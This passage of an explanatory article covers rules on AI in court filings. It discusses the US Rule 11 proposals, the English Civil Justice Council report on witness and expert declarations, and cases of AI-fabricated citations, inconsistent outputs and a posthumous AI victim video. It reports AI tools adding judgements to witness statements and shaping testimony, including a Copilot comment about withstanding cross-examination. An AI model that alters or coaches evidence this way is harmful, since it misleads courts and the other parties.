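On 29 May 2026 Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed a national version of her state's certificate. In *Rules Suggestion* (2026), she asked for an addition to Rule 11 so that individual judges would stop issuing their own orders on AI. These orders can differ even between judges in the same courthouse, and a lawyer who appears before both must follow both orders.

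The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, the civil-procedure counterpart of Furman's committee, had the question on its agenda for 21 October. Baker Botts reported that the papers prepared for the meeting advised against an AI certificate because the present rule already gives courts the tools they need. That reasoning fits *Mercante*, where the judge easily found a violation, but it does not address Barksdale's concern about conflicting local orders.

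The four-hour meeting also covered limits on class actions and investor funding of lawsuits, according to Law360's *6th Circ.'s Sutton Floats Class Action Limits At Judiciary Panel*. The outcome on Rule 11 remains uncertain. In late November, the US Courts' list of civil rules documents still had no minutes for the meeting. Any amendment would have to go through the same slow process as draft Rule 707.

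### When the words are the evidence

A judge can test a legal argument by reading the law, so it matters little who or what wrote the argument. But a witness statement is useful only because it records what a particular person saw or heard. If a program supplies some of the content, the statement loses value even if every sentence is true.

The Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, based its recommendations on this difference. Its working group, led by Sir Colin Birss, published a final report on 29 October 2026. Lawyers would not have to declare that they had used AI to draft a claim or a written argument, but a named professional would take responsibility for each document. A new practice direction (an official supplement to the court rules) would set out the duty to verify and the penalties for misuse.

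Witnesses of fact, who describe events and do not offer expert opinions, would face a stricter rule and have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), AI generates content by producing or modifying it, even unintentionally, and influences content if, without writing any of it, AI affects how someone selects, analyses, develops or evaluates it.

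The interim proposal in February focused more on the type of help AI gave. Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) summarises it as saying that AI should not generate, edit or rephrase any part of a witness statement, while the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) exempted transcription and spell checking. The final version focuses on the result of that help, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Unlike Rule 707, it therefore needs no technical definition of AI, but the witness must judge what a program has done to their evidence.

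### Translating, tidying and expanding the neighbour's account

Suppose the neighbour in the van case writes his account in Portuguese and has a program translate it, and the program turns a mild word for the impact into "smashed". This changes his evidence, but the court can discover the change because English court rules already require the original and a human translator's certificate of accuracy. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), the CJC wants the rules to make clear that both requirements also apply to AI translations.

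Suppose he writes in English, "Van come back fast i think, hit the window." A spelling tool that returns "The van came back fast, I think, and hit the window" has not changed the substance. If he asks for a more professional tone, he may get "The van reversed at excessive speed and struck the window." This removes his doubt and adds a judgement he never made, that the speed was excessive. Under the CJC's definition, AI has modified the content, even if he only wanted better grammar.

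A witness who checks an AI-written statement for errors may still miss how the AI has changed his account. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee whose AI assistant turns notes on a failed software project into a polished account. The facts may come from the employee, but the assistant may emphasize some over others or make one event sound like the cause of another. A witness who reads the polished account may sincerely agree with it, particularly if it fits what he already believes.

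Expansion is usually an easy case. If the neighbour asks for more detail and the program adds that the van gave no warning sound, it has generated evidence. If the program instead asks him, "Did you hear a warning sound?" and he types "no", the sentence is his own. The program has still affected which facts he included, so it may have influenced the statement, though a solicitor could have asked him the same question.

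Some reasons to treat the solicitor differently are that she has professional duties, knows she must not suggest an answer, and can lose her career if she does. The CJC compares AI that shapes testimony to witness coaching, which English law prohibits. In the criminal case *R v FGD* (2026), the Court of Appeal warned that the ban covers coaching by AI, and said that courts and lawyers should discourage witnesses from using AI to prepare.

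The word "influenced" may still be too broad. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, worries that it could cover a tool that analyses an interview transcript or puts raw evidence in chronological order. The CJC wants the rules to identify which activities count, and a good list would help. Without one, a cautious witness might avoid harmless software, and the delivery company might spend part of the trial arguing about a sorting tool.

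The neighbour can best protect himself by writing or dictating his account before he opens a chatbot, and by keeping that version and any later exchanges. The company's lawyer could then compare them and ask about each change. If the neighbour keeps only the polished statement, by the trial he may remember its wording better than the accident and no longer know which details came from him.

### People without lawyers

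The working group's terms of reference covered only lawyers, but so many people raised the use of AI by unrepresented parties that the group asked for guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". The witness declaration would also apply to unrepresented parties, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026).

If the shopkeeper sues without a lawyer, she may use a chatbot to draft her claim, which describes the accident and argues that the company must pay. She then has to describe the same accident in a witness statement without letting a chatbot shape it. A lawyer would understand why the two documents are different, but the shopkeeper might paste a paragraph from one into the other.

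A ban on AI would deprive her of help she may have no other way to get. But unchecked use burdens everyone else, because a chatbot can produce fifty pages as easily as five and the company has to pay someone to answer them. Birss has suggested a strict page limit for setting out a case. That would control the length without asking judges to work out who wrote the text, though it would not make the content more accurate.

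None of this is in force. The committee that writes England's civil procedure rules must now consider the recommendations, and Gowling WLG thinks changes could arrive in April 2027.

### Experts: Kohls, Weber and Cornwall

An expert's exact words usually matter less than her method. The CJC would therefore let experts use AI but require them to declare any use that generated or influenced the substance of their report. They would also have to give the other side enough information to test the work, including the tool's name where necessary.

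In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a maker of political parody videos and a Minnesota legislator challenged the state's law against election deepfakes. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, relied on an expert declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock said he had used GPT-4o while drafting, and that it had supplied references where he had left notes to add them.

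In January 2025 the federal judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded Hancock's declaration and refused to accept a corrected one from the state. Hancock maintained that his scientific points were sound, and they may have been. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and its false references destroyed the judge's trust in the rest. She suggested that lawyers ask their witnesses whether they have used AI and, if so, whether they have checked what it produced.

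In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust in a New York state court, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculation of losses. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, used the court's computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have become by 2021. Three attempts gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

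Those figures differ by only about 0.3 per cent, which might not matter in an estimate. But with the same assumptions, the calculation has one right answer, and a spreadsheet would return it every time. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should be subject to a *Frye* hearing. If the expert had kept his question and Copilot's answer, the other side could at least have found out which assumptions the program had used.

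Disclosure of AI use can be incomplete. In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a 2026 English case about the care of three children, an independent social worker first said that she had used Copilot to organise information and help with drafting. In court she accepted that it had generated one entire report from her notes. Two reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination.

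The expert insisted that the conclusions were hers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026) explains that the judge could not place significant weight on her evidence, partly because of the AI use and partly because her reasoning lacked rigour. The court described a sliding scale from spelling help to AI authorship. It is hard to tell from a finished report where it falls on that scale, and the expert's first account of her drafting would have put hers near the spelling end. Access to the notes would have been more useful than her description.

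A declaration might therefore have prompted a useful test of the sums in *Weber* and an earlier look at the notes in *Cornwall*. It would not have corrected the references in *Kohls*, because someone still had to look them up.

### Christopher Pelkey speaks at his killer's sentencing

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage dispute in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Before the sentencing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote what she thought her brother would have said, and her family used AI to make a video of him saying it.

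The figure on the screen told the court that it was an AI version of Pelkey, so nobody was deceived. It addressed Horcasitas, said that in another life they might have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness in it. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum for manslaughter and a year more than prosecutors had requested.

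Wales was entitled to speak for her family, and the jury had already reached its verdict without seeing the video. But no witness could have given this statement, because it reported the present feelings of a dead man. Wales, who had not forgiven Horcasitas herself, wrote the words, and the video's face and voice made her guess about the dead man's feelings look like his own testimony.

His lawyer, Jason Lamm, filed a notice of appeal within hours and expected the higher court to consider whether Lang had relied improperly on the video. That would be difficult to prove, because a plea for forgiveness should, if anything, shorten a sentence, and Lang gave the longest sentence he could. But the video may also have made Pelkey more sympathetic and his death seem to deserve more punishment. Wales could have avoided the dispute by reading the script aloud herself, so that Lang heard the same message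 from a sister imagining what her brother would say.
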